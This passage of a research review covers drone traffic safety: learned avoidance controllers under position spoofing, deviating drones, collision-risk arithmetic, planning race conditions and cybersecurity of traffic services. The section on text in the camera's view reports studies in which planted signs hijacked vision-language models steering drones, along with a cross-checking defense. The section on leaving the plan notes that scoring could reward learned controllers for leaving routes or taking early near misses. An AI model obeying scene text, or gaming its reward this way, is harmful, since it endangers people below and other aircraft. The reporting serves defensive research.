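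A bigger limitation is that the adversary corrupts each picture independently of the others. At 35% corruption, the chance that five pictures in a row are all false is about 1 in 190, so a misled drone nearly always gets a chance to correct itself within a few seconds. Real spoofing can shift a position slowly, so that every picture is false but consistent with the last. Zongo and colleagues did not test this, and they expect their network's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. They also assume that broadcasts arrive on time.

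*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same group, comes closer to that case. It simulated about 65 drones per episode, with an error at every step chosen to make neighbors seem farther away and less threatening. A network trained only on accurate traffic data had 0.02 near misses per episode with correct positions, 0.19 with the error at a quarter of its full strength, and 0.67 at full strength, which was again up to 60 meters along each axis.

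One remedy is to correct the picture before the network receives it, by showing each pair of drones as closer together by the error their reported positions might contain. With the correction set for 70% of the full error, near misses fell from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. When the positions were already correct, near misses rose from 0.02 to 0.08, though over 100 episodes that is two events versus eight. Letting a simple rule overrule the network's actions hardly helped. The correction depends on the real error staying within the assumed limit and on the headings being right. A spoofed position that has drifted several hundred meters would be far outside that limit.

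### One drone among obstacles, six robots in a team

In two studies from Cranfield University in England, the network chooses the drone's whole path among moving obstacles. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained one ordinary controller and four hardened ones, with an adversary contributing between 10% and 40% of each hardened controller's actions during training. In flight, the software switches among the five, favoring the one whose value predictions the current disturbance has shifted least. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a single controller and strengthened the disturbance in small steps, a method known as a curriculum. At each step, they kept the controller's prediction errors close to those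 of the previous step so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for weaknesses by feeding false observations to some members of teams that had learned to cooperate within safety limits. The results all come from simulation.

| Study | Craft | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | Drones on two routes, each tracking up to five neighbors | False pictures at random steps, up to 60 meters off per axis | Almost no near misses up to 35% corruption, against 25% for the baseline |
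| Panda and Guo | One drone, four moving obstacles | Calculated errors in everything the drone observes | About 5% to 10% more conflict-free flights than other robust methods |
| Panda and colleagues | One drone among moving obstacles, eight of them in one test | A constant false position, never used in training | 99–100% of flights arrived, against 20–24% for the best other robust method |
| Zhu and colleagues | Six agents controlling robots or road vehicles | Small errors for some agents, chosen with full knowledge of the controllers | More safety violations while task performance stayed normal |

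The 99–100% figure is the share of flights that reached their destination within 500 steps, which Panda and colleagues warn is not a measure of safety on its own. They did count conflicts in a separate test with eight obstacles, where the adapted controller had fewer than the controller it was adapted from. But the position error in that test was 0.05 units, about 3% of the 1.5-unit protective radius around the drone, while the errors in the Zongo study were up to 60% of the near-miss distance along each axis.

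In the same study, when controllers were given a constant false position, one with no special training reached its destination more often than several hardened ones. Training a controller to handle one disturbance can make it perform worse under another.

Zhu and colleagues tested six agents controlling a simulated robot hand. With one training method, the safety cost was zero without interference and 21.4 when three agents received false observations, yet the task score rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. If drones behaved the same way, an operator who tracked only completed deliveries and flight times would not notice that the drones were passing too close to one another.

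The upper limit on the added safety cost in a single step provably grows with the square of the number of misled agents, so doubling their number quadruples the limit. The measured costs grew more slowly. For another method on the same task, one, two and three misled agents added about 6, 12 and 19 points, which is nearly proportional. The unaffected agents appeared to change their behavior to compensate.

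### A neighbor that deviates on purpose

Tolerance of false observations probably does not carry over to a neighbor that deviates on purpose. The mathematical guarantees cover only the case in the Zongo model, where the drone's picture is wrong but the real traffic keeps behaving normally. When a neighbor deviates on purpose, the drone's picture may be accurate, but the neighbor does something that no drone did in training.

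Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,000 experiments in four simulated settings, including a quadcopter swarm. Controllers that tolerated random errors in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received false observations. Under mild disturbances, controllers that cooperated better were also more robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

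A drone's commands can also be corrupted after its controller has chosen the right action. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested this with a single drone. When one type of command was altered, an ordinary learned controller completed 40% of its missions. A controller designed to withstand false sensor data did only a little better, at 50%, because the sensor data was correct. Adding a network that repaired the commands on their way to the motors raised the completion rate to 95%.

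A controller is also limited by the actions it can choose. Suppose a drone in the Zongo design meets a stray drone flying straight toward it along the same route, both at 20 meters per second. The stray drone comes within 100 meters ten seconds after it enters the 500-meter range. If the first drone slows as fast as the design allows, to the minimum of 7.5 meters per second, this takes about 14 seconds. No amount of training would prevent the near miss, because the network can't turn, climb or stop the drone.

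The Cranfield controllers are better equipped for this. They can steer in three dimensions, and their obstacles follow set paths without giving way, so the drone can't learn to expect other traffic to avoid it. But an obstacle on a set path is more predictable than a drone whose operator, or attacker, keeps changing its course.

The Frisco simulations show how much a controller adapts to the other fleet in its airspace. Two learned fleets with different aircraft had 0.22 near misses per episode of about 12 minutes, compared with 0.006 for a learned fleet that had trained alongside a rule-based one. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues also tested fleets that changed speed at random, but only against each other. Flying a trained fleet among those random fleets would have been a simple first test of whether it can cope with drones that ignore the rules.

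### The same mistake in every copy

Operators have a good reason to install one network on all their drones, because copies that train together coordinate well. In the Frisco simulation with different aircraft, drones of the same fleet had 0.02 to 0.03 near misses with one another per episode, compared with 0.15 between fleets. Part of the gap comes from the layout, since the two companies' routes merge. But rule-based fleets on the same routes had about 0.25 in each group, so training together probably helped too.

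Drones running copies of the same network tend to make the same choice when they have similar pictures of the traffic. For example, two drones may approach a merge at equal distances, each with false data that puts the other well behind. If both speed up, they reach the merge together. The network gives each action a probability, and the drone picks one at random using those probabilities. This can lead the two drones to act differently, but if the network assigns 95% to speeding up, both will still do it about 90% of the time.

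If every drone in an area has the same position error, the distances between them are still correct. The danger is greatest at the edge of the area, where drones with the error meet drones without it. If the drones there run the same neural network, they may all misjudge the edge in the same way.

Li and colleagues found that sharing one network's parameters among all agents, a standard practice, can reduce robustness. This is a reason to give a fleet some variety, but variety also has drawbacks. When both Frisco fleets flew the same aircraft with separately trained networks, they had 0.30 near misses per episode, nearly all between the two companies' aircraft. Whether variety does more good than harm when positions are false is still an open question.

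### When leaving the plan pays

A trained network tends toward whatever earns the most points, and neither the Zongo nor the Frisco scoring includes a penalty for leaving an operational intent. Such a penalty could matter even for a drone that can't leave its route, because an operational intent also limits when the drone may be in each block of airspace. On the 10-kilometer Frisco routes, the two learned fleets took 7.2 and 8.9 minutes on average, compared with 5.9 and 7.1 minutes for the rule-based fleets. If a supplier had filed tight blocks based on the faster times, many of the slower drones would have been outside them while still on their routes.

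If engineers used the Frisco scoring for a network that can steer, the network could score higher by leaving its route. The scoring deducts 0.05 points for every three seconds a drone flies 300 meters from another drone, and adds 0.1 points once for completing a delivery. Thirty seconds at that distance in a busy corridor would lose 0.5 points, five times what the delivery earns. A detour outside the filed blocks would avoid that loss, and the only penalty would be a tiny deduction for the extra time.

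The same scoring can also reward a drone for having a near miss. A near miss carries a one-point penalty and removes both drones from the simulation, so they can't lose any more points. If future points counted in full, a drone that would otherwise spend much more than a minute 300 meters from another would lose fewer points by having the near miss right away. Future points count for somewhat less, which weakens the incentive. The trained networks apparently didn't learn to do this, since about 98% of flights finished without a near miss.

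Panda and Guo reward short paths and penalize closeness to obstacles, but their setup has no filed route. In shared airspace, such a controller would leave its blocks whenever a shorter way was open. Engineers could add a penalty for leaving, but they would have to set its size carefully. If the penalty is too small, shortcuts will still earn a higher reward, and if it is too large, the drone may stay in its block when it should dodge.

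### Text in the camera's view

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, can also give a drone a false picture of its surroundings. Researchers are testing them for rare situations that are hard to cover with written rules, such as finding an emergency landing site. Because these models can read, they may treat words in the scene as instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed misleading text in the camera's view. In simulation, it changed the model's decision in up to 72.8% of attempts during emergency drone landings and up to 95.5% when a drone was tracking objects from the air. The success rate reached at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. The researchers had refined the text to be as misleading as possible, so an ordinary sign would presumably succeed less often. But the text also worked in scenes they hadn't used to develop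 it, so if a storm forces several drones running the same model to land in the same district, one sign could mislead them all.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a simulated drone that had to choose a safe rooftop. An unprotected model chose a roof with people on it because text there labeled it safe. With a defense that compared the text with what was visible, the model recognized the contradiction and chose a safe roof. Ignoring all text would be a simpler defense, but it would also discard real warnings. In one of the paper's driving tests, an unprotected model drove on despite a sign reading "Road Closed".

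## How much does a deviating minority raise the risk of collision?

Filed plans protect two drones from colliding with each other only if both follow them. When one drone in ten deviates, collisions can therefore rise by far more than a tenth, even though the plans of the other nine don't conflict.

Some simple arithmetic, which comes from no published study, shows the effect. Suppose a share d of the drones deviates and any two drones are equally likely to meet. Each drone keeps to its plan with probability 1 − d, so both drones in a pair do so with probability (1 − d)². The share of pairs that include at least one deviating drone is therefore

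1 − (1 − d)²

This is 2% of pairs if 1% of the drones deviate, 19% if 10% do, and 44% if 25% do. When d is small, the share is close to 2d.

An affected pair may never come near each other, and two drones that keep to their plans can still collide because of small errors. Estimating the number of collisions from the number of affected pairs therefore requires an estimate of how well the plans prevent collisions when every drone follows them.

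### A quarter of Denver's flights outside the system

Evans, Egorov and colleagues from Airbus and Johns Hopkins University provided such an estimate in their 2023 paper, *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*. They simulated 100 to 600 drone flights an hour over a 5-by-5-kilometer area of Denver. Half were parcel flights from warehouses, and 20% were inspections along roads and railways. Another 15% were point-to-point flights, representing medical deliveries between hospitals. The remaining 15% went out and back, as hobbyists' and police drones do. The mix followed the FAA's expectations, which the agency based on waivers it had already granted.

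If a flight took part in strategic deconfliction, a scheduler delayed its take-off until its blocks of airspace no longer overlapped those of earlier flights. The paper describes no avoidance in flight, so the results show the effect of planning alone.

The researchers defined a collision as two drones coming within 3 meters of each other horizontally, about the width of one drone. With deconfliction, collisions were too rare to count reliably, even in about 400,000 simulated flight hours per configuration. The researchers therefore counted losses of separation, in which two drones came within 42.5 meters of each other horizontally, the average width of the blocks. To estimate collisions, they multiplied that count by the share of losses of separation that ended in a collision without deconfliction. That share was 0.176 in a simpler scenario.

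The absolute numbers may be inaccurate. Neither threshold accounts for vertical separation, so drones that passed safely above one another may have counted as collisions. The conversion also assumes that close approaches are equally likely to end in a collision with and without deconfliction. Comparisons between runs are more reliable, since most of these problems affect every run.

When all flights took part, deconfliction cut collisions by about 99%, however heavy the traffic. When only 75% took part, that benefit shrank by 41%. In the simpler scenario, with random out-and-back flights over a much larger area, full participation also cut collisions by about 99%, but the benefit shrank by only 25% when participation fell to 75%.

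Suppose there would be 1,000 collisions a year without deconfliction. Full participation prevents 990 of them and leaves 10. Losing 41% of that benefit means preventing only 584, which leaves 416. The table compares this with the pair arithmetic, assuming that plans prevent no collisions in pairs that include a drone outside the scheme and 99% of collisions in all other pairs.

| Share of drones outside the scheme | Pairs affected | Collisions by pair arithmetic | Collisions in the Denver simulation | Collisions in the simpler simulation |
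|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 2% | 30 | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| 10% | 19% | 198 | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| 25% | 44% | 443 | 416 | 258 |

The Denver result is close to what the pair arithmetic gives. When a quarter of flights are outside the scheme, there are fewer than half as many collisions as with no scheme, but about 40 times as many as with full participation.

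It is unclear why the simpler scenario lost so much less. Perhaps drones outside the scheme still made their plans visible, so a participating drone that filed later could plan around them. A pair would then be unprotected only if the second drone to file was outside the scheme, which would be true of exactly 25% of pairs. But the description gives no indication that the two scenarios treated these drones differently, so this does not explain the 41% in Denver. Evans and colleagues suggest only that participation may matter more in more complex traffic.

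Other operators could plan around a drone that never joined the scheme if they knew its route, but they could not plan around one that joined and then left its plan. The 44% figure is therefore probably the better guide for deviating drones.

Deviating drones also raise the risk for operators who follow the rules. If 10% of drones deviate, a rule-abiding drone meets a deviating one in about a tenth of its encounters. By the same pair arithmetic, its collision risk rises about elevenfold, from 1% of the unprotected level to about 11%. A deviating drone loses the protection in every encounter, so its risk is about 100 times what it would be if all drones kept to their plans.

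### Why small errors hardly mattered

Evans and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether drones stayed inside their blocks 95% or 99% of the time. This finding applies only to small, random errors, so it does not contradict the rest of their results.

The simulated drones had errors in speed, heading and altitude that varied around zero, and the researchers paired these errors with block sizes that produced the target conformance rate. When such a drone leaves its block, it still follows its planned route and is usually only slightly outside. It would collide only if a neighboring drone were close to the shared edge at the same moment. The researchers left wind and other weather for later work. They ran the 99% case only in the simpler scenario and assumed that the effect would also be small in Denver.

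Fleets with the same average conformance rate can have very different collision risks. If 100 drones together spend 95% of their flight time inside their blocks, each drone might be outside for 5% of its flight, a few meters at a time. Or 95 drones might never leave their blocks while the other five are never inside theirs, because someone has diverted them. In the second fleet, nearly 10% of pairs include a deviating drone, and the pair arithmetic gives about 107 collisions instead of 10.

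### Aircraft that ignore a "wait" command

Drones that can track each other's movements may be able to compensate in flight for one that breaks the rules. In *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols*, Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps at intersections. They simulated 90 aircraft, 15 on each of six routes, which met at two intersections. The aircraft flew at 60 knots and could hover, and their departure times were not coordinated to avoid conflicts. The study counted a loss of separation when two aircraft came within 150 meters of each other.

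The researchers tested three ways of deciding who may enter an intersection, all borrowed from computing, where many programs share a processor or many computers share a cable:

- **First come, first served, with random waiting.** An aircraft waits outside while traffic from another route is moving through. If two enter at the same time, both stop and wait for a random period of between 4 and 400 seconds.
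- **Nearest first.** Aircraft also wait outside an occupied intersection, but if two enter at the same time, the one closer to the center continues.
- **Taking turns.** A central controller opens the intersection to one route at a time, for up to 400 seconds.

When every aircraft obeyed, all three methods reduced losses of separation to zero. The researchers then gave each aircraft a fixed chance of ignoring every "wait" command during its flight. The table shows the average number of losses of separation in 100 simulated episodes.

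| Method | 10% ignore commands | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with random waiting | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Nearest first | 2.98 | 5.26 | 6.30 | 6.36 |
| Taking turns | 3.39 | 6.04 | 8.07 | 9.98 |
| No method (baseline) | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Random waiting did best because it relies least on the other aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is already crossing when another enters against orders. Under random waiting, the first aircraft stops whether or not the other one does. Under "nearest first", it keeps going if it is closer to the center, because the other is supposed to give way. When aircraft take turns, the one whose turn it is proceeds as if no other will enter. Random waiting still fails when the intruder enters so close that stopping can't prevent a collision.

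It is not entirely clear which events the table counts. According to its caption, they are losses of separation between compliant aircraft, but according to the text, compliant aircraft had none with each other, and the events were between a compliant aircraft and a non-compliant one.

If a fraction d of the aircraft ignore commands, pairs in which one aircraft ignores commands and the other follows them make up 2d(1 − d) of all pairs. That is 18% when a tenth of the aircraft ignore commands and 48% when four tenths do. The number of events under turn-taking grows in nearly the same proportion, which supports the text.

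If the text is right, the baseline of 51 events makes the methods look better than they were. It seems to include every pair of aircraft on different routes, while the other rows leave out encounters between two non-compliant aircraft. A fairer baseline would be 18% of 51, or about 9 events, in the first column and about 24 in the last. Against that baseline, taking turns prevented around 60% of the events, "nearest first" about 70%, and random waiting about 97%.

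The results are encouraging, but the rule-breakers were unusually predictable. They stayed in their corridors, at constant speed and altitude, and ignored only the command to wait. A compliant aircraft could therefore predict a rule-breaker's path and stay out of it by stopping. Stopping would help little against a drone that might come from any direction.

The count also leaves out encounters between aircraft on the same route. Hovering protects an aircraft from crossing traffic, but Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a non-compliant aircraft may come too close while overtaking one that is hovering at an intersection. In the runs where all 90 aircraft obeyed, they spent 6% to 7% of their flight time hovering under the first two methods and 16% when they took turns.

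### What a dodge is worth

Detect and avoid can protect a drone when another one is not following its plan. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report*, simulated detect and avoid without any strategic deconfliction, for traffic over an urban area south of Paris. They counted approaches within 50 meters horizontally and 15 meters vertically. Detect and avoid reduced these by a factor of 4.5 for air taxis, 7 for surveillance drones, about 10 for drones crossing the area, and 22 for drones in a busy corridor between two airports.

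Air taxis benefited least because the system was switched off during vertical takeoff and landing, and all their remaining close approaches were over the districts where they took off and landed. Parcel drones also climb and descend on each flight, so they might have the same weakness with a similar system.

These figures can be combined with the ones from Denver only for drones that are off their routes but still broadcast their true positions, because the aircraft near Paris learned each other's positions from broadcasts. If 10% of drones deviated in this way and dodging prevented nine in ten of the remaining collisions, the 198 in the table would fall to about 20.

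The same model includes failures that affect every aircraft in a region at once. *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues) gives loss of the control link and less accurate satellite positions as examples. In the 2021 report, these failures raised the risk only slightly, even when both happened together.

This result may understate the danger. Stroeve and colleagues point out that arrivals and departures were not coordinated, so the ordinary risk was already high and hid much of the effect. Each failure also began at a random moment in a 12-hour run and could end before the run did, so many flights may never have been exposed to it. The same failure could raise the risk by a much larger factor in a well-organized system.

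Amazon engineers have simulated an avoidance maneuver that doesn't depend on broadcasts. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 simulated encounters between an MK30 drone and a helicopter, light airplane, ultralight or balloon whose pilot was unaware of the drone. The drone's sensors could reliably detect the other aircraft only within a kilometer, which left seconds to react. Without a maneuver, 980 encounters ended in a collision, defined for most aircraft as coming within 7 meters horizontally and 3.5 meters vertically.

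Steering directly away from the point where the intruder should pass left 81 collisions. A better method left 34 by steering the drone away from the whole plane in which the intruder was likely to be. This method took into account that the drone knows an intruder's direction more precisely than its distance.

Some of those collisions happened only because the drone left its route, 48 with the simpler method and nine with the better one. The drone could normally move up to 30 meters in any direction. When the engineers halved its vertical room, the better method left 12.7% of the original collisions instead of 3.5%, and the simpler method outperformed it. Over a city, other drones' routes may limit vertical room in the same way.

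### When avoiding one drone means meeting another

When a drone dodges, it temporarily leaves its plan. In the Denver simulation, blocks were 42.5 meters wide on average, so a drone in the middle of one would leave it after moving about 21 meters sideways. Amazon's maneuver takes the drone up to 30 meters off its route, and the drone doesn't start to return until 20 seconds after the dodge began. Callari and colleagues warn that straying too far from the route can create a secondary conflict where many drones are flying. They simulated one drone and one intruder at a time, so their results give no estimate of how often this would happen.

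Air traffic researchers have long called this the domino effect. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) defines it as one aircraft's maneuver causing another to maneuver, and so on.

An intruder can cause a collision between other aircraft. In *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), two to eight aircraft are flying in line in a single corridor when an intruder enters. The first aircraft brakes to below the minimum permitted speed, and those behind have to react. When the aircraft kept a fixed distance from one another, collisions followed at every spacing tested except 1,200 meters. No collisions occurred when each aircraft calculated its distance using a rule from self-driving cars that accounts for speed and braking ability.

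The second method also seemed to let traffic through faster than fixed distances of 800 meters or more, but the travel times come only from runs without collisions.

Small delays can set off similar effects across a network. In *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025) simulated drone traffic above the streets of central Vienna, with 120 new flights a minute. They counted an intrusion whenever two drones came within 32 meters of each other. One planning method gave each drone a precise arrival time at every point on its route. Another limited how many drones could pass an intersection within a short period and left the drones to avoid any remaining conflicts in flight.

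When all flights ran on time, precise scheduling was about as safe as the strictest traffic limit, which allowed one drone per intersection in overlapping 20-second periods. In further simulations, each flight had a 30% chance of leaving late, with an average delay of 10 or 30 seconds. Intrusions then rose markedly under precise scheduling, partly because late drones flew faster to catch up, but changed little under the traffic limits. The strictest limit made flights about 20 seconds longer, or roughly 5%.

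These drones stayed on their routes, but their delays were enough to undermine a plan that depended on exact timing. Badea and colleagues describe a feedback loop that they had seen in earlier work, in which drones maneuver to avoid one another and fall behind schedule, traffic builds up in some places, and the crowding forces more drones to maneuver. A drone flying across the network against its plan could start the same process even if it never came close to hitting anything, and any delay in replanning would add to the problem.

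How far the disturbance spreads depends on how full the airspace is. In *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport* (2026), close encounters and avoidance maneuvers became much more frequent once the simulated airspace held more than 121 drones. That number applies only to that airspace and avoidance method, but other simulations also have a tipping point. In *Real-time Traffic Simulation and Management for Large-scale Urban Air Mobility* (2024), when aircraft relied only on their onboard systems, congestion began where corridors crossed and spread through the network. Fewer aircraft got through a crossing once the number there passed a critical level.

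Deviating drones could push traffic past such a point by taking up space and by making other drones slow down or wait. Ten of them might therefore cause only a few extra conflicts on a quiet morning but widespread congestion at dinner time.

Most of these models don't simulate the consequences of a collision. In *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025), drones that collide vanish from the simulation immediately, so they can't fall onto others. Its successor, *PB-STDG* (2026), and the model that Stroeve and colleagues used do the same. This simplification is reasonable for comparing guidance methods, but it leaves out any further collisions that the first one causes.

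### Many drones deviating together

None of these simulations includes a group of drones that deviate together, and there appears to be no published estimate of how such a group would affect other traffic. In Denver, the flights outside the scheme were ordinary trips. Murthy and colleagues chose their rule-breakers independently and at random. The regional failures near Paris affected many aircraft at once, but nobody was directing those aircraft toward a particular place.

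Researchers have considered hostile intent mainly for single drones. In *Collision Risk Assessment between UAS and Landing Aircraft in Restricted Airspace*, Wang, Tan and Low model the worst case, in which an unidentified drone near a Singapore airport heads for the flight path of a landing airliner. *Game-theoretical approach to decentralized multi-drone conflict resolution and emergent traffic flow operations* (2023) proposes that when sensors or communications are likely to fail, a drone should treat others as potentially hostile, which it calls the "demon drone" scenario. This would make each drone more cautious, but if every drone did it all the time, they would presumably need more space, and fewer would fit into the same airspace.

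The pair arithmetic assumes that any two drones are equally likely to meet. That is no longer true when the deviating drones gather in one place, which may partly explain why a group could be worse. If each flight lasted ten minutes, the busiest traffic in the Denver simulation, 600 flights an hour, would put about 100 drones over the 25 square kilometers at once, or four per square kilometer.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 drones deviate. If they are scattered, 19% of all pairs include at least one of them. But if all ten converge on a square kilometer where four other drones are flying, the 14 drones there form 91 possible pairs, up from six. Of those 91 pairs, 85 (93%) include at least one deviating drone.

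These pairs are not all equally dangerous. The 45 pairs among the ten strays may still be safely spaced if a shared position error has shifted all ten equally. The other 40 pairs each combine a stray with one of the four ordinary drones. Each ordinary drone would have ten strays to avoid in its square kilometer, but would usually have none if the strays had scattered.

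## Can the traffic services replan every flight in time?

A drone can dodge a stray in a few seconds, but any other flights planned through that airspace need new routes. If an authority closes the area, every flight planned through it has to replan at once. In a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 40 such flights slowed the planning software so much that a single conflict check could take nearly 30 seconds, when a drone in the air had only a minute to get a new plan.

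The delay comes from the version numbers that a supplier must send with each plan to prove that its check was up to date.

### How one accepted plan undoes another supplier's check

Suppose a closure over Wylie forces Flytrex and Wing to replan at the same time:

1. Flytrex's supplier finds three plans near its new route, collects their blocks and version numbers, and starts comparing.
2. Wing's supplier starts later but finishes first. It files a plan nearby with the same three version numbers, and the directory accepts it. There are now four plans.
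3. Flytrex's supplier finds no conflict and files its plan with three version numbers. The directory rejects the plan because the fourth number is missing.
4. Flytrex's supplier fetches Wing's new blocks and starts again. If another plan arrives in the meantime, this check will be out of date too.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on who finishes first. In automated tests, InterUSS confirmed that its directory rejects an overlapping plan with a missing version number and returns the plan the supplier overlooked.

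The rule keeps unchecked plans out, but it slows planning. A plan restarts only when another plan has been accepted, so the system as a whole continues to accept plans, although no particular flight is guaranteed to have its plan accepted.

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the restarts build up. If nearby plans change at random, r times per second on average, and a check takes t seconds, the chance that nothing changes during the check is

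e^(−rt)

The table applies this to a one-second check while 40 other plans enter the same area. The figures are based on the directory accepting those plans at a steady rate. This overstates the problem somewhat, because restarts would slow the others down too.

| 40 plans accepted within | First check succeeds | Five checks in a row fail |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 99% | Almost never |
| Five minutes | 88% | Almost never |
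| One minute | 51% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 26% | 22% |

Slow checks fail far more often. With 40 plans in 30 seconds, a three-second check would succeed on the first try only about 2% of the time.

Stray drones add to the changes, because a plan gets a new version number each time its supplier redraws the temporary block around the drone. If ten drones strayed and their suppliers redrew each block every ten seconds, there would be one change a second, almost as many as from 40 new plans in half a minute. The changes would continue until the drones landed or recovered.

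### Forty plans in half a minute

In an experiment published in September 2025, Jessen measured the delay in a simulated network with two suppliers and one directory. The suppliers held plans for 40 future flights when a closure, of the kind police might request for a VIP visit, required new plans for all 40. At the same moment, a drone already in the air could no longer keep to its plan, for example because winds were stronger than expected. It had 60 seconds to regain conformance. If it failed, its operator had to declare a contingency and might have to end the flight early.

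When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, the 95th-percentile time for a conflict check was nearly 30 seconds, including restarts, so about one check in 20 took longer.

A conflict check determines only whether a proposed route is free of conflicts. The supplier also has to compute the route, the operator has to accept it, and someone has to send it to the drone, all in the remaining half minute. Amazon's MK30 covers about 900 meters in that time at cruising speed.

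Other operators can still learn about the stray drone during the overload. Under the ASTM standard, a supplier can declare a flight nonconforming or contingent without sending any version numbers, so it can do this even while other flights' plans keep changing. But a drone that could have recovered may run out of time and become contingent, and the larger blocks of airspace around it then force more flights to replan.

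Jessen's result comes from one scenario with very simple planning. The simulated suppliers checked only for overlaps and rejected any overlapping plan without looking for another route or negotiating. A real supplier would try a second route, which would need a second check.

Other simplifications may have made the network look slower than a real one. The simulation allowed each plan at most five attempts, so a total of 30 seconds means each attempt averaged at least six. That is a long time to compare a few dozen plans, which suggests that slow software or a heavily loaded network contributed. Better software could shorten each attempt and so reduce the number of restarts.

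The real directory also has a different structure. In the NASA memorandum *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, Rios (2024) explains that several organizations can host synchronized copies, partly so that the service survives a failure and partly so that nobody has to pick a single host. Keeping the copies consistent can take time, a delay that Jessen's single directory avoided. The 30 seconds are therefore not a forecast for Dallas, but the race is part of the protocol and gets worse as plans arrive faster.

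The surge in the experiment, 40 plans in 30 seconds, is 1.3 per second. Zipline wants to make 130,000 deliveries a day in Arizona, which would average three per second over a twelve-hour day, even without an emergency. Those flights would be spread over two metropolitan areas, and Zipline's software could put them in order before filing, but the surge was still small compared with the traffic that companies are planning.

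### What a slow connection does

In a second test, Jessen followed one of the first supplier's flights while slowing the second supplier's connection to the directory. At the original speeds, the flight never got a place. It got a place more often as the second supplier's connection slowed, although its own plan had not changed.

A delay at one flight's supplier can ground another flight even if their routes don't overlap. Suppose route B overlaps both A and C, but A and C don't overlap. If C's plan arrives first, it blocks B, and A is free to fly. If a delay at C's supplier lets B's plan arrive first, B blocks both A and C. Jessen's flights had indirect conflicts of this kind.

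A supplier could gain an advantage by moving its servers closer to the directory. A denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service until it responds slowly or not at all, could put a supplier at a disadvantage. The attacker wouldn't need to control a drone or alter a plan. For a flight still on the ground, the result might be a late delivery, but a drone in the air could lose the seconds it needs to recover. Jessen slowed the connections without simulating an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how severe one would be.

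An attack that overloaded the directory would affect everyone. Drones already in the air could keep following their plans, but suppliers couldn't file new ones. Warnings about stray drones might not get through either, because suppliers use the directory to find out whom to notify.

### False plans, false closures and silent suppliers

The traffic services can also cause trouble when every drone is flying as planned. A false plan reserves airspace that nobody will use, and because the earlier of two plans with equal priority stands, other operators have to fly around that airspace or wait. This wastes capacity but doesn't bring drones closer together. Deleting or moving the plan of a drone already in flight is more dangerous, because other suppliers could then approve routes through its path.

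A false closure would have the same effect as the real one in Jessen's experiment, where one notice forced 40 flights to replan. Under the ASTM standard, a supplier needs separate permission to publish closures, so the damage depends partly on how many companies hold that permission and how well they protect it.

If a supplier stops responding, other suppliers can still find its flights' approximate locations in the directory but can't get the exact blocks of airspace, so they may have to avoid a much larger area. If one of that supplier's drones strays, it may go unreported.

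These weaknesses come partly from dividing the work among many companies. An article in Aerospace America makes this point about air taxis, which would rely on private suppliers for services that the FAA normally provides over its own secured network. Each supplier gives attackers another possible way in.

### What signatures and permissions can prevent

NASA has worked on both the overall architecture and the messages between suppliers. *Developing a Cybersecurity Architecture for Extensible Traffic Management (xTM)* (Lewis, Ali and Freeman) describes a project that checks each phase of a flight, from preparation to landing, for six types of threat, including false identities, altered data and denial of service. The project aims to recommend security controls to regulators and companies.

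NASA's 2022 memorandum *Non Repudiation* argues that suppliers who exchange data directly need a way to prove who sent a message, especially when no government service acts as an intermediary. A digital signature lets the recipient verify the sender and detect any alteration, and it prevents the sender from plausibly denying the message later. NASA, the FAA and companies have tested such signatures for drone traffic. The FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion*, a set of slides, recommends changing the directory to require signed messages and validate the signatures.

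Signatures would make it much harder for an outsider to file a plan in a supplier's name. They wouldn't stop the supplier, or an intruder who had taken over its systems, from filing a false plan with a valid signature, although investigators would at least know where the plan came from.

Miranda, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments*, built a working copy of the open-source network with mock suppliers and wrote a guide for testing its security. They recommend keeping the databases off the public internet and having their computers verify one another's identity. Access tokens, the suppliers' digital passes, should expire quickly and grant only the permissions each supplier needs, and logs should be impossible to alter. The guide covers the shared infrastructure but not the suppliers' internal systems, which could also produce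 a false plan.

Suppliers have not always enforced permissions reliably. In earlier NASA flight tests, seven suppliers together responded correctly to 89.7% of unauthorized data exchanges, just below the 90% target, and two of them missed it individually, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NASA announces results of UTM performance trials for data security, message latency*.

The traffic software company Unifly later let security specialists attack its system during real flights. *Unified UTM Cybersecurity Model* (Vanderheyden, 2023) describes three sets of 20 flights: the first without attacks, the second under attack, and the third under attack after Unifly had strengthened the system. The company reduced the number of security requirements it did not fully meet from 26 to 11. But the specialists still found 16 vulnerabilities, down from 18, and rated two of them high, down from three.

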